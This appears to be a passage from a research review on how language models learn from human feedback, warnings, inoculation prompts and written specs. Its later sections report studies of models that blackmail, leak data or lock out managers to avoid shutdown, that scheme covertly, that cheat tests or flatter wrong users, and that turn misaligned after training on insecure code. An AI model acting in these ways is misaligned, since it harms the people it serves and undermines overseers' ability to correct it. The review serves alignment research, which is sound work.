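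MacGlashan, Ho and colleagues (2017), in *Interactive Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback*, tested whether people give feedback of this relative kind. Online workers trained a virtual dog to reach a yellow tile as fast as possible without crossing green ones. In the first two rounds, some people saw a dog that walked straight through the green, others saw one that took a detour around it, and the rest saw one that took the shortest permitted route. In the third round every dog took the detour. The researchers then compared people's responses to its first step, on a scale from −50 to 50:

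| What the dog had done before | Mean response | Median response |
|---|---|---|
| Crossed the green tiles | 9.8 | 24 |
| Taken the detour | −18.3 | −23.5 |
| Taken the shortest permitted route | −10.8 | −18 |

People who had seen a bad dog tended to praise the same step that everyone else tended to punish. The evidence for the praise was weaker, because responses to the formerly bad dogs varied widely.

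MacGlashan and colleagues propose that such feedback resembles the advantage function:

$$A^\pi(s,a) = Q^\pi(s,a) - V^\pi(s)$$

$V^\pi(s)$ is the long-run value of carrying on as usual from situation *s*, and $Q^\pi(s,a)$ is the value of taking action *a* now and then carrying on as usual. Suppose that crossing the green is worth 2 points, the detour 5 and the shortest permitted route 8. The detour then has an advantage of 5 − 2 = 3 for a dog that always crosses the green, and 5 − 8 = −3 for a dog that always takes the shortest route. These signs match the direction of people's responses. For a dog that already takes the detour, the advantage is zero, but people punished that dog too, so the formula doesn't capture their impatience with a learner that has stopped improving.

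A learner built on this idea, called COACH, changes its behaviour in proportion to the feedback and treats zero feedback as "carry on". MacGlashan and colleagues used it to teach five behaviours to a wheeled robot. They contrast it with an earlier system, TAMER, which treats feedback as depending only on the action, not on what the learner usually does. When a trainer gradually stops praising a skill that the robot has mastered, TAMER can unlearn that skill.

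Every algorithm that learns from people thus contains an interpretation of its teacher, even if its developer never thought of it as one. The learners in these studies all receive a number after a step, but they take it to mean different things:

| Learner | What a reward means |
|---|---|
| Sophie's Q-learning | This situation is worth that many points |
| TAMER | This action is that good, whatever you usually do |
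| The dogs that read feedback as comments | This is what I want you to do here |
| COACH | This is better than what you usually do |

None of these interpretations accounts for the trainers who rewarded an empty bowl because they wanted Sophie to pick it up. A learner also has to interpret the absence of a reward. Loftin, MacGlashan and colleagues (2014) observed that some trainers use silence as a signal, and designed algorithms that take the trainer's strategy into account.

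### Teaching in words

People can use words to express separately what a slider combines. For example, "Better than the floor, but use the dishwasher" rates what the robot did and also tells it what to do. To find out what people say when nobody restricts them, Sumers and colleagues had 104 pairs of online workers play ten rounds of a game with a chat box. In each round, one worker, the learner, had eight seconds to steer a robot and collect coloured shapes worth between −10 and 10 points each, but couldn't see the values. The other, the teacher, could see the values, watched the round, and then wrote as much as they liked.

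A classifier sorted the teachers' messages into three forms:

| Form | Example | Share of rounds | What it tells the learner about |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evaluative | "Keep it up excellent" | 63% | The shapes it just collected |
| Descriptive | "I think Yellow is bad" | 34% | A feature, wherever it occurs |
| Imperative | "Top left would have been better" | 6% | The shapes it should have collected |

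The shares add up to more than 100% because a teacher could use several forms in one round. Teachers tended to start with descriptions and switch to praise as the learner improved. A system that recorded only their ratings would therefore lose the most information at the beginning, when the learner knows least. The low share of imperatives partly reflects the game, in which it was easier to say which shapes were good than to describe the best route. People would probably use more imperatives when telling a household robot where to put a plate.

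Sumers and colleagues then built three artificial learners. The literal one estimates how positive a message sounds, works out which features it is about, and looks for feature values that explain the tone:

$$\zeta \sim \mathcal{N}(f^\top w,\ \sigma^2)$$

Here ζ is the tone, *f* lists the features the message is about, *w* is how much this teacher values each feature, and σ² allows for noise. If the learner has just collected pink squares and reads "Keep it up excellent", it raises its estimates of how much the teacher values pink and squares.

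The pragmatic learner added two rules based on Grice's maxims. It treated a message with no obvious tone, such as "pink circles", as a recommendation. It also lowered the value of features the teacher didn't mention, on the assumption that a helpful teacher mentions whatever is worth collecting. The third learner, a small neural network, had to learn from 388 rounds of human play how messages relate to values. The researchers expanded this data by swapping the colours and shapes.

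Another 148 people taught these learners live. As a percentage of the best possible score, the literal learner averaged 34.7, the neural network 35.0 and the pragmatic learner 42.8. Human learners had averaged 44.3, though seeing their scores after each round helped them somewhat. Two simple rules about what people leave unsaid therefore closed most of the gap between the literal learner and human learners.

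This looks like the opposite of what Milli and Dragan found with demonstrations, where the literal robot did better with real people. The difference is probably because a chat message in this game is only meant to inform, while a demonstrator also has to complete the task. In *Showing versus doing*, Ho, Littman and colleagues (2016) found in two experiments that people demonstrate differently when they mean to teach, but a robot still has to work out how much of a given demonstration is teaching. The pragmatic learner's rules were also cruder than a full model of the teacher's reasoning, and the researchers had tuned them to this game. The rule about unmentioned features could easily backfire in a kitchen. If someone said that the blue plates go on the top shelf, the learner might wrongly infer that he dislikes the white ones.

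The same three learners also received messages that teachers had written to human learners. They scored 30.6, 25.3 and 38.2, in the same order as before. The difference between live and recorded teaching wasn't statistically reliable overall, but learners with a live teacher improved more from round to round. A live teacher can respond to the mistake a learner just made, while recorded messages, which make up most training data, were written in response to another learner's mistakes.

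### Requests that also reveal preferences

People often reveal what they like while asking for something else. In Lin and colleagues' flight-booking game, each pair of user and assistant played six rounds, with the same hidden preferences throughout and three new flights each round. After the first round, the assistant could either guess which flight to book or ask the user for another message. Correct guesses earned points and wrong ones lost them, so a user who explained their preferences early could save effort later.

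Users handled this in different ways. "i like the flight that is $64" identifies a flight and says little about why. "anything but american" is almost purely a preference. Many messages fell in between, such as "one stop that is short", which identifies a flight and also hints at what the user wants in general. The model of Lin and colleagues allows for both purposes:

$$p(u \mid \theta) = \alpha\, p_{\text{action}}(u \mid \theta) + (1-\alpha)\, p_{\text{reward}}(u \mid \theta)$$

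Here *u* is the message and θ is the user's preferences. The first term covers messages that get the right flight booked now, the second covers messages that describe the user's tastes, and α sets the balance between them. At α = 1, the model learns about preferences only through the flight that the user asked for. The researchers measured the full model's 12% advantage over that version on the 91 highest-scoring of their 813 games. The pairs in those games had communicated best, so the gain might be different with people who explain themselves badly.

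### When descriptions beat instructions

In simulations, a guide helping a listener pick mushrooms switches from instructions to descriptions when the listener will visit more patches alone, because "take the spotted red mushroom" is useless in a patch without one. *How to talk so AI will learn* (Sumers, Hawkins and colleagues, 2022) tested whether people do the same.

The 99 participants each played a mushroom guide who advised 28 tourists. The guide saw the first patch each tourist would visit and knew whether the tourist would then visit zero, one or three more patches, which the guide couldn't see. For each tourist, the guide chose one message from nine instructions and 16 descriptions. Participants preferred instructions for tourists who visited a single patch and descriptions for the rest. Almost all participants used both, and instructions made up 43% of the 2,772 messages.

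The researchers then gave these messages to artificial listeners and calculated how well each would do, on average, across all possible patches:

| How the listener interprets the message | Average reward |
|---|---|
| Literally | 0.79 |
| As advice for one patch | 0.83 |
| As advice for four patches | 0.91 |
| As advice for the number of patches the guide knew about | 0.93 |
| As advice for a number of patches it infers from the message | 0.94 |

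The best listener takes an instruction as a sign that the guide was thinking about this patch, and a description as a sign that the guide was thinking further ahead. This listener did slightly better than the one that knew the true number, because the guides didn't follow the theory exactly. Advice like this also sped up later learning from experience. Over 25 further choices, the best listener in the table lost about a fifth less reward to poor choices than a learner that had received no advice.

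All of the pragmatic gain came from instructions, which yielded 0.42 more on average when the listener considered why the guide had given them. Descriptions yielded 0.07 less with the same reasoning. It assumes that speakers will exaggerate when this helps the listener, but the participants almost always told the truth. A kitchen robot could therefore look for the reason behind "put that plate in the sink" but take "I only use the sink when the dishwasher is broken" more or less literally.

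### What small games leave out

In most of these experiments the researchers decided what the participants wanted. Teachers received a list of shape values, flight preferences or mushroom scores, and the mushroom guides could look theirs up at any time. None of them had to work out their own preferences, and none changed their mind halfway. The learners could also easily tell what the words referred to, because there were only a few colours, shapes and corners to talk about. A household robot that hears "the good plates" has to work out which plates the speaker means before it can infer why the speaker mentioned them.

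Payment probably made the teachers more diligent than usual. In several studies, they could earn a bonus that depended on how well the learner did, which gave them a reason to make themselves understood. A user who types one complaint and leaves has no such incentive. The mushroom study also removed 20 of its 119 recruits for failing comprehension or attention checks. That is sensible when testing a theory of careful speakers, but a deployed system can't exclude its careless users.

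The participants also knew they were teaching, and in the live experiments they could watch the learner respond. Neither is true of someone who writes a warning on a web page, so the results may not apply to such text. None of the learners was a modern language model, which wouldn't need a special rule to recognise "pink circles" as a recommendation.

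## Experiments with warnings and descriptions in training text

When a user asks a language model for help, the web pages it trained on are not in its prompt, so a warning on one of those pages matters only if training on it changed how the model behaves in other contexts. This requires out-of-context reasoning, which means using facts learned in training that do not appear in the prompt. Researchers test for it by training a model on invented statements, which can't have been in its earlier training data, and then giving it prompts that omit them.

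### Acting on a description

Berglund, Stickland and colleagues (2023), in *Taken out of context*, invented seven chatbots and wrote a description of each. Pangolin, for instance, answers in German, and Aardvark responds to a country's name with its international calling code. They trained OpenAI's GPT-3 on the descriptions but not on any of the chatbots' replies. They then asked it a question in English and had it answer as Pangolin. The prompt didn't mention German, so the model could answer correctly only by using the description.

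At first, the training data contained 300 copies of a single sentence about each chatbot. The trained model performed the right task at most 6% of the time, compared with 2% for the untrained model, and Berglund and colleagues attributed the difference to noise in the grading. When they replaced the copies with 300 rewordings, such as "Want German? Talk to Pangolin", accuracy rose to 17%. They also tried adding examples of other chatbots performing their tasks, which might have taught the model that descriptions predict behaviour, but this did not help without the rewordings.

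Berglund and colleagues leave open why rewording helps so much. One plausible reason is that a model can learn to predict 300 identical sentences by memorising a string of words, whereas 300 different sentences have little in common except the link between Pangolin and German. Word order also matters. A model trained on "Johann Xavier Smith was the mayor of Icardsville in 2014" did not produce his name when asked who the mayor was, so a model that sees a fact stated in only one order may be able to recall it only in that order. These results suggest that a model may learn little from a rater's comment that appears once in a dataset, but more from a warning that thousands of programmers have repeated in their own words.

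Even small models learned to recall a description when asked for it. Acting on the description was harder, and model size helped more with this than with recall. The models also struggled to combine information from separate documents. In one setup, one set of documents said that the company Latent made Pangolin, another said that Pangolin speaks German, and the prompt mentioned only "Latent's AI assistant". The best model scored 9% across all the tasks in this setup.

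A description that a model rarely acts on can still affect later training. Berglund and colleagues rewarded LLaMA-7B, a smaller model from Meta, for writing positive film reviews, and gave it a reward ten times larger for writing in German. The prompt named Pangolin but didn't mention German. After 500 training steps, a model that had already been trained on the descriptions of Pangolin answered in German 88% of the time. A model trained on the same data without those descriptions never learned to get the larger reward.

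### From behaviour back to the description

In *Out-of-Context Abduction*, Imran, Lamb and Atkinson (2025) reversed the task. Abduction is inference to the best explanation, such as concluding from a wet lawn that it has rained. They trained two OpenAI models, GPT-4o and the smaller GPT-4o mini, on descriptions of three chatbots, then showed them a conversation in one chatbot's style and asked for their name.

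After seeing one or more German replies, GPT-4o called itself Pangolin at least 84% of the time. It did so 49% of the time without seeing any replies, so the examples strengthened an existing tendency. It couldn't identify Albatross, which gives wrong yes-or-no answers. It named Axolotl, which uses words that begin with vowels, less often after seeing Axolotl's replies than before. GPT-4o mini didn't reliably identify any of the three. Imran and colleagues suspect that the difference comes from model size, but a comparison of two models isn't enough to establish that.

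The Axolotl description did help GPT-4o learn faster when it was trained in stages on answers with more and more vowel-initial words. The model trained on the description reached 50% after four rounds, while a model that had not been trained on it took seven. The description again made no difference for GPT-4o mini.

Imran and colleagues propose two mechanisms. The model might go from German replies to the description "answers in German", and then from the description to the name. Or training might have placed the name and the description close together in the model's internal representation, so that activating one activates the other. Asking which chatbot would *not* have written these replies could distinguish the two mechanisms, because an association alone cannot represent "not". The same limitation would matter for warnings, since "do not use this function" associates the function with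 programming just as a recommendation does.

Wang, Engels and colleagues (2025), in *Simple Mechanistic Explanations for Out-Of-Context Reasoning*, found evidence that the mechanism can be about as simple as an association. A language model represents text as long lists of numbers, and researchers can influence the model by adding a fixed list, called a steering vector. Wang and colleagues trained Google's Gemma 3 12B on tasks such as choosing the cautious option in many scenarios, without labelling it as cautious. The training changed only a small add-on and left the original model as it was. The add-on shifted the model's numbers in nearly the same direction whatever the text was, even for a passage about the Battle of Trafalgar. In the model trained on cautious choices, that direction corresponded to words like "cautious" and "lowering". When they trained a single steering vector instead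 of the add-on, the model still described itself as cautious.

Training may therefore sometimes just add a constant push towards a concept the model already had, even when the model seems to have reasoned about the training data. Wang and colleagues didn't test chatbot descriptions or warnings, but if training on insecure code mostly pushes a model towards insecure code, a warning beside the code would do little to change that.

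### Code marked "DO NOT USE"

Enkhbayar (2025), in *Learning from Negative Examples*, tested warnings directly. He trained Llama-3.2-3B, a small model from Meta, on ordinary code mixed with one of several kinds of text about security flaws. He then asked for programs that could plausibly contain such flaws, like database queries, and measured how often they did:

| Training text | Vulnerable output | 95% interval if each rate comes from 30 outputs |
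|---|---|---|
| Vulnerable code presented as correct | 83.3% | 66–93% |
| Vulnerable code with warnings such as "DO NOT USE" | 76.7% | 59–88% |
| Prose about the flaws, without code | 33.3% | 19–51% |
| Mentions in fiction and news | 23.3% | 12–41% |
| None (the model before training) | 16.7% | 7–34% |
| Extra examples of secure code | 10.0% | 3–26% |

Every output from the model trained on warnings also contained the warning. Enkhbayar concludes that the model learned what tends to follow "DO NOT USE" rather than what the words mean, as the prediction objective encourages.

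The intervals in the table do not come from the paper, which gives no sample size. The smallest sample that could produce all six rates is 30, with 25, 23, 10, 7, 5 and 3 vulnerable outputs. A sample of 60 could also produce them, as well as two other figures in the paper, 12% and 88%, that a sample of 30 could not.

Enkhbayar's small samples support one of his claims much better than the other. Warnings clearly failed to prevent the model from learning the code. The rate was 60 points higher than before training, and even with 30 outputs the 95% interval for that increase runs from about 36 to 75 points. Enkhbayar also describes the warned and unwarned code as equivalent training signals because a test found no significant difference between them, but that result doesn't show that the two rates are equal. The observed difference is 6.7 points. With 30 outputs per condition, the interval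 runs from a 27-point reduction due to the warnings to a 14-point increase, and with 60 it still runs from a 21-point reduction to an 8-point increase. Measuring the difference to within 5 points would take roughly 500 outputs per condition. The doubling from prose alone, from 5 to 10 out of 30, could also easily be chance (p ≈ 0.23).

These intervals account only for random variation in the model's outputs. Training the same model again on the same data can give a different result, and the paper reports no repeated runs.

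To explain the result, Enkhbayar used a sparse autoencoder, a tool that rewrites a model's internal state *h* as a sum of a few recognisable parts chosen from thousands:

$$h \approx b + \sum_i a_i d_i$$

Each $d_i$ is a fixed direction called a feature, $a_i$ is how strongly it is active, and $b$ is a constant. Most of the $a_i$ are zero at any moment. A public catalogue links one feature to patterns of code execution. Its strength was 150 to 180 when the model wrote vulnerable code, with or without a warning, and less than 20 when it wrote secure code. A simple classifier trained to recognise vulnerable code without warnings also recognised vulnerable code with warnings. Enkhbayar takes this to mean that the model doesn't separate describing a flaw from committing it.

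That goes further than the evidence. Both sets of outputs contained vulnerable code, so they would share features for vulnerable code even in a model that had registered the warning. A better test would be to find features that respond to the warning and check whether changing them changes the code. The analysis also used Google's Gemma-2-2B rather than the model in the table.

Enkhbayar reports that setting four related features to zero while the model wrote code left 88% of its outputs vulnerable, but setting them to zero during training reduced that rate to zero. Instructions to write secure code had no effect, but telling the model that its training might be compromised also reduced the rate to zero. The experiments with instructions are hard to interpret because one of them starts from a rate of 7%, even though the model normally writes vulnerable code 77% of the time.

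The study has one author, covers only code and uses models with no more than 3 billion parameters, far smaller than leading systems. Its measure also counts bad code the same whether or not it is labelled "DO NOT USE". A user who asks for a database query gets an unusable answer either way, but only the unlabelled code is likely to end up in a product. Every output of the warning-trained model carried the label, so the study can't show how often that model would write the same code without it.

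### Instructions that change what training teaches

Two groups reported in October 2025 that adding a sentence to training examples can greatly change what a model learns from them. In their method, called inoculation prompting, the developer adds an instruction that asks for the *unwanted* behaviour, trains on the examples as usual, and leaves the instruction out when people use the model. In the kitchen example, the recording would begin with someone telling the man to stack his plates in the sink today. That instruction would explain why the plates are there, so the robot would be less likely to learn to stack them in the sink as a habit.

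In *Inoculation Prompting*, Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025) trained Alibaba's Qwen2.5-7B model on answers to maths problems written entirely in Spanish and in capital letters. When every training example included the instruction "You always respond in Spanish", the trained model answered a neutral prompt in English capitals 75% of the time. When the instruction was about capitals instead, it answered in Spanish with normal capitalisation 96% of the time.

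Tan and colleagues suggest that the instruction works by making the behaviour less surprising. In next-token training, the push on the score of the recorded token is proportional to

$$1 - p$$

where *p* is the probability the model already gave it. Suppose a model gives the first Spanish word a probability of 1% without the instruction and 95% with it. The push falls from 0.99 to 0.05, so training has little left to change. Capitals remain as surprising as before, and the model learns those.

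They also tried the method on insecure code. Earlier research had found that a model trained to write such code without telling the user often misbehaves in unrelated conversations, for example by giving dangerous medical advice. Researchers call this emergent misalignment. Adding "You are a malicious, evil assistant" to the training examples nearly eliminated it in OpenAI's GPT-4.1. An instruction that described the flawed code also worked, but a similarly worded one that didn't mention the flaw did not.

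An instruction could work because of a meaning the model had learned in earlier training. In another experiment, Tan and colleagues first taught a model that an assistant called Alice speaks German. The instruction "You are Alice" then inoculated that model against learning German, but it didn't work on a model that hadn't been taught about Alice.

In *Inoculation Prompting*, Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues (2025) tested four other behaviours: writing code that cheats by passing only the visible test, agreeing with users who are wrong, giving toxic replies, and using a false rule to score restaurant reviews. Suitable instructions reduced all four and mostly preserved the useful skills in the same data. Irrelevant instructions, such as a ban on writing in C#, did much worse. Instructions that produced a behaviour more strongly before training were generally better at preventing the model from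 learning it, with correlations from 0.57 to 0.90. But small changes in wording can matter. "Behave as if the above solution is correct" worked far better than the same sentence beginning with "Respond".

### Form and meaning

Inoculation prompting shows that words in training data can affect a model's behavior, but models don't follow their meaning very faithfully. In *Conditional misalignment*, Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) trained GPT-4.1 on a small set of answers that matched Adolf Hitler's biography, mixed with ordinary examples. Without an added instruction during training, the model later called itself Hitler 31% of the time when a question used the answer format from those examples. After training with the instruction "When roleplaying, adopt an unexpected character", it almost never did so unless the instruction was put back, and then it nearly always did. The instruction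 "Never adopt any unexpected characters" often had the same effect, although it means the opposite.

Results varied greatly from one training run to the next. With the prompt "When roleplaying, be funny!", some models never called themselves Hitler and others did so 90% of the time. A different inoculation instruction left far fewer accidental triggers. When GPT-4.1 trained on its own answers to trivia questions rather than another model's, the original instruction still triggered misbehaviour, but an instruction with the opposite meaning did not.

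Later work supports this. *Inoculation Midtraining with Learned Neologisms* (2026) used an invented marker word to label the unwanted behaviour, and a negated sentence containing the marker often still triggered the behaviour. *Hidden-State Similarity Predicts Re-Elicitation After Inoculation Prompting* (2026) found that a prompt tends to bring the behaviour back if it puts the model into an internal state like the one it was in during training. Similarity of internal states predicted the behaviour better than similarity of wording or meaning, although the evidence is a correlation in two Qwen2.5 models. *Don't Inoculate Everything* (2026) found that giving some examples a neutral prompt instead of the instruction reduced leakage on average across six set-ups, but increased it in one. The contrast between examples with and without the instruction may help a model learn when to produce the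 behaviour.

### Learning which sources to rely on

A model could also learn from experience which statements are reliable. *Implicit meta-learning may lead language models to trust more reliable sources* (Krasheninnikov, Krasheninnikov and colleagues, 2023) tested this with statements that gave famous people made-up aliases, such as "xyz" for Cleopatra. Each statement began with one of two meaningless character strings, which served as the names of two sources. The training data also included questions and answers about the aliases, such as "What did xyz do?" and "Queen". One source's statements always agreed with the answers, and the other's never did.

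The researchers then trained the model, Pythia with 2.8 billion parameters, on new aliases from both sources, this time without any questions. Afterwards, it answered questions about the new aliases better when the aliases came from the source that had been right before, although it had received no instruction to prefer either source. The difference was small but held up over 20 training runs. It grew with model size and first became noticeable at about 1 billion parameters.

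Part of the explanation may lie in how one training step affects another. When a model takes a small step of size η to learn a statement, its loss on a related question changes by about

$$\Delta L_{\text{question}} \approx -\eta\, \nabla L_{\text{question}} \cdot \nabla L_{\text{statement}}$$

Each ∇*L* is a gradient, which describes how the loss changes as the model's weights change. If the two gradients point in similar directions, learning the statement also improves the answer, but if they are at right angles, the model can memorise the statement without answering any better. Krasheninnikov and colleagues found that the gradients were more closely aligned for the reliable source, even before the model had trained on that source's new statements. They don't know exactly what causes this. They also can't explain why the model did best with a third source, which it had never seen before,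 when they asked directly for the person behind an alias.

Berglund and colleagues found a much clearer effect in a simpler test. Two invented news outlets disagreed about what 60 chatbots do, and further text showed which outlet was right about 40 of them. GPT-3 then had to state the task of each of the other 20. When one outlet had been right 100%, 90% or 75% of the time, the model gave that outlet's version in 98%, 100% and 92% of cases, respectively. However, the model only had to repeat a description, and early attempts to make it act on the more reliable outlet's description were inconclusive.

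In a side experiment, Krasheninnikov and colleagues replaced the source names with "is" and "is not", which was the closest they came to testing a warning. The model's answers reflected the "is" statements more than the "is not" statements when it was asked who an alias stood for, but not when it was asked about facts such as where the person had lived. Ordinary negation therefore had only an unreliable effect in a small model.

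### What would reconcile the results

The studies of insecure code disagree less than they seem to. Tan and colleagues found that their inoculated models still wrote insecure code when asked for programs without the instruction. Models whose training examples asked for insecure code for teaching purposes did too, about as often as models trained on the same code without that explanation. Enkhbayar found something similar. The added words mainly reduced misbehaviour outside programming, which he didn't measure. Even there, the protection was incomplete. Dubiński and colleagues found almost no misbehaviour in GPT-4.1 models trained on the teaching examples, but it rose to 7.1% when they put similar classroom wording around ordinary questions.

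The results from Wichers and colleagues are harder to reconcile with the other findings, because their instructions did reduce the specific behaviour the instructions described. Naming the behaviour doesn't fully explain the reduction, since the teaching examples also named it and the insecure code persisted.

The position of the words probably matters. An inoculation instruction is part of the prompt, so the model learns to respond to it rather than to write it. Enkhbayar's model learned to write the warning, and by writing it first, it recreated the conditions under which it had learned to write bad code. His data also did little to train the model to write something else after a warning. In the experiments on sources, by contrast, the answers elsewhere in the data made it useful to tell the two sources apart.

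An experiment could separate these explanations by training copies of one model on the same vulnerable code, each with a different added sentence. The sentence would appear in either the prompt or the reply, and would request the code, forbid it or mention something irrelevant. Experimenters would train each version several times, test every run on ordinary requests with hundreds of outputs, and count labelled and unlabelled code separately. If position matters, moving "DO NOT USE" from the reply to the prompt should reduce the vulnerable code. If the model responds to meaning, a request and a prohibition in the same position should have different effects. If the words work only by making the code less surprising, a prohibition could reduce the vulnerable code as much as a request does, provided the model already predicts bad code after a prohibition.

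## Experiments on telling a model what its developers intend

Developers write long descriptions of how their models should behave, and this explicit communication could be included in training data. OpenAI's *Deliberative alignment* (2024) objects that models had to infer the desired behaviour from large sets of labelled examples, although the safety standards behind the labels already existed in plain language. As with guidelines for human raters, the standards shaped the labels but were not themselves in the training data. OpenAI partly blamed this for models helping with harmful requests and refusing harmless ones.

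### Putting the rules into the training data

OpenAI took a reasoning model, which writes out a chain of thought before it answers, and trained it to be helpful without any safety data. It then gave the model users' requests together with the relevant safety rules and collected its chains of thought and answers. Another model, also given the rules, filtered out the poor ones. OpenAI deleted the rules from the prompts and trained the model on the remaining examples. Finally, it applied reinforcement learning with a reward model that also had access to the rules.

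The deletion is the important step. If *x* is the request, *s* the safety rules, *c* the chain of thought and *y* the answer, then OpenAI samples with the rules and trains without them:

$$(c, y) \sim p(\cdot \mid s, x), \qquad L = -\log p(c, y \mid x)$$

To predict the chains of thought well, the model must learn the content of the rules they refer to. The answers then follow those rules, so learning to predict the answers teaches the model to act on the rules. Enkhbayar's model had the same prediction objective and also learned to write an explicit warning, "DO NOT USE", but the faulty code came next in its training data.

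In OpenAI's example, a user asks in a simple cipher how to take payments for an adult website without the police tracing them. The model decodes the request, recalls the policy on helping people break the law, and refuses.

OpenAI found that o1, its first model trained this way, was harder to trick than GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro, and was also less likely to refuse harmless requests. But o1 differs from those models in many ways. OpenAI says the older models failed partly because they lacked time to think, and the comparison can't separate the benefit of thinking from the benefit of learning the rules.

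*Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training* applied the method to two later models, o3 and o4-mini, with rules against covert actions such as lying, falsifying work or hiding rule violations. On 26 tests unlike the training tasks, covert behaviour fell substantially but didn't disappear. Some of the improvement probably came from the models detecting that they were being tested, and later training for capabilities reduced the benefit.

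### Documents that explain a demonstration

Deliberative alignment teaches the rules and the behaviour together, whereas Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026), in *Model Spec Midtraining*, taught the rules first. A model spec, also called a constitution, is a developer's written description of how its model should behave. The researchers had a language model write many documents that discuss the spec and resemble ordinary web text. After pretraining, they trained a model on these documents, a technique called synthetic document fine-tuning, and then on demonstrations of the behaviour. In the kitchen example, the robot would first learn from many texts that the household uses the sink only when the dishwasher is broken, and then learn from the recording of the man. The texts would not be in its later prompts, so the method depends on out-of-context reasoning.

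Li and colleagues first tested this with chats in which an assistant prefers some cheeses to others, such as cream cheese to Brie. Someone with those preferences might like affordable things, or American things, or just those cheeses. The researchers trained one copy of the small model Llama 3.1-8B on documents that explained the preferences by affordability, and another on documents that explained them by a fondness for America. They then trained both copies on the same chats. Afterwards, the copy with the affordability documents preferred cheaper items in areas like art, transport and fashion, while the copy with the America documents took more pro-American positions on economic and cultural questions. Since the chats were identical, the difference must come from the documents.

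It might still have little to do with explaining the cheese. Documents that praise American things could make a model more pro-American by themselves. Baines, Bostock and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-Testing Alignment Midtraining*, therefore measured what the two kinds of training achieve together beyond the sum of their separate effects:

$$I = T_{\text{both}} - T_{\text{chats}} - T_{\text{documents}} + T_{\text{neither}}$$

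*T* is how strongly the model shows the value in question. Suppose it prefers the cheaper item 50% of the time with neither kind of training, 55% after the chats alone, 60% after the documents alone and 65% after both. Then *I* is zero, because the combined effect equals the sum of the separate effects. If both together gave 80%, *I* would be 15 points, which would suggest that the model had used the documents to interpret the chats.

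Baines and colleagues repeated the experiment as closely as they could on six models, measuring *I* for two values in each. Six of the twelve measurements were clearly positive, one was marginal and five were indistinguishable from zero. In Llama, *I* was 16 points for America and about −4 for affordability, which could be chance. In three of the models, the America documents had a stronger effect without the cheese chats than with them. The replication used one training run per condition and some reconstructed data, so it doesn't refute the original. But it suggests that much of the effect came from the documents alone, and that models of this size don't reliably use an explanation to interpret a demonstration.

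### From cheese to blackmail

Li and colleagues also tried the method on a more serious problem, agentic misalignment. In tests of this, a model working as a company's email agent discovers that the company may replace it and has an opportunity to prevent this through harmful acts, such as leaking confidential information or putting an employee in danger. They wrote a spec about self-preservation that explains how fear of being shut down can distort judgement and draws on Buddhist ideas about impermanence. The demonstrations were short chats with no tools and no threat of replacement.

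They used two versions of Alibaba's Qwen models with 32 billion parameters:

| Training | Misalignment, Qwen2.5 | Misalignment, Qwen3 |
|---|---|---|
| No added training | 68% | 54% |
| Demonstrations with chains of thought | 48% | 14% |
| Documents, then demonstrations | 5% | 7% |

The middle row is modelled on the supervised part of deliberative alignment. Li and colleagues report that documents alone also did far worse than the combination. Adding documents to the demonstrations reduced misalignment by 43 percentage points in Qwen2.5 but only 7 in Qwen3, where the demonstrations had already achieved most of the improvement.

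The advantage also depends on how many demonstrations a developer has. Li and colleagues kept the documents at 41 million tokens and varied the number of demonstrations from 1,250 to 80,000. With the documents, Qwen2.5 needed about 40 times fewer demonstrations to get a similar result. Qwen3 needed about 60 times fewer without chains of thought and 10 times fewer with them. But as the number of demonstrations grew, Qwen3 models trained only on demonstrations with chains of thought caught up with those also trained on the documents. Both groups approached zero, where the test is too easy to reveal any remaining difference. For a company with plenty of good demonstrations, the documents might mostly reduce how many it needs to use.

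### Rules with and without reasons

Developers disagree about how much a spec should explain. A model that knows why a rule exists may be able to work out what to do in cases the rule doesn't cover. But values can be vague, and a longer list of explicit rules leaves fewer gaps. Li and colleagues compared three specs built on the same five rules. The first contained only the rules, the second added the values and motives behind each rule, and the third split each rule into many narrower ones until it was as long as the second. They used the same amount of training text for each spec.

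Both longer specs led to less misalignment than the bare rules. The clearest advantage for reasons concerned what Li and colleagues call policy misuse, in which a model reinterprets its own safety rules to justify a harmful act. A rule about protecting company data might become an excuse for locking out the manager who plans to replace the model. They counted how often this appeared in the models' reasoning:

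| Spec | Policy misuse, Qwen2.5 | Policy misuse, Qwen3 |
|---|---|---|
| Rules only | 20% | 6% |
| Rules with narrower rules | 12% | 2% |
| Rules with reasons | 2% | 0% |

Extra rules also helped, so some of the benefit of giving reasons may come from saying more about each rule. The gap between 12% and 2% in Qwen2.5 is harder to explain that way, since the two specs were the same length. The corresponding gap in Qwen3 is too small to add much evidence.

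Reasons look more helpful in these results than in NVIDIA's experiment, where a reward model did slightly better without its raters' explanations. But the reasons differed greatly in quality. NVIDIA's raters each wrote a sentence or two about one answer, in their own way. Li and colleagues' documents restate a few consistent reasons in many forms, and Berglund and colleagues had already found that rewording a description helps a model act on it.

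### Correct behaviour and good explanations

Anthropic found the same problem in its Claude 4 models, which sometimes resorted to blackmail in fictional tests where they faced a shutdown. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) attribute this to gaps in safety training, which consisted almost entirely of ordinary chats. They think that in an unfamiliar situation with tools and a dramatic plot, the model fell back on what it had learned in pretraining about how AIs behave in stories. One piece of evidence is that Claude Sonnet 4 behaved worse when the AI in the scenario had a name other than Claude.

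Kutasov and colleagues tried the obvious remedy, which was to train on similar scenarios in which the assistant declines to misbehave. They generated tens of thousands of scenarios and, after filtering, trained on about 10,000 transcripts. They measured the effect on three tests: blackmail, sabotage of research, and framing someone for a crime.

| Data added to Claude Sonnet 4's training | Average misalignment |
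|---|---|
| None | 22% |
| Transcripts with correct behaviour | 15% |
| Transcripts with correct behaviour and better reasoning | About 3% |
| Nearly three times as many tokens of those | About 1% |
| Advice to users who face a dilemma | About 1% |
| The same advice without a final rewrite | 19% |

To get the better reasoning, they gave the model extra instructions while it wrote the transcripts, such as to weigh its uncertainty and to work openly within established rules. They deleted these instructions before training, as in deliberative alignment. The assistant declined to misbehave in both sets of transcripts, but with the instructions it was more likely to discuss its ethical obligations instead of ignoring the opportunity to misbehave. Results were similar when they limited every dataset to 8,000 transcripts, so the number of transcripts doesn't explain the difference.

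The result for the advice data is more surprising, because in that data the user faces the dilemma and the assistant only gives advice. Training on 3 million tokens of it had the same effect as training on about 85 million tokens of test-like scenarios. In the last step of preparing the advice data, Claude read the relevant part of Anthropic's constitution and rewrote each answer to fit it better. Without this step, nearly all of the benefit disappeared. The constitution therefore affected the trained model through Claude's edits, and its text didn't have to appear in the training data.

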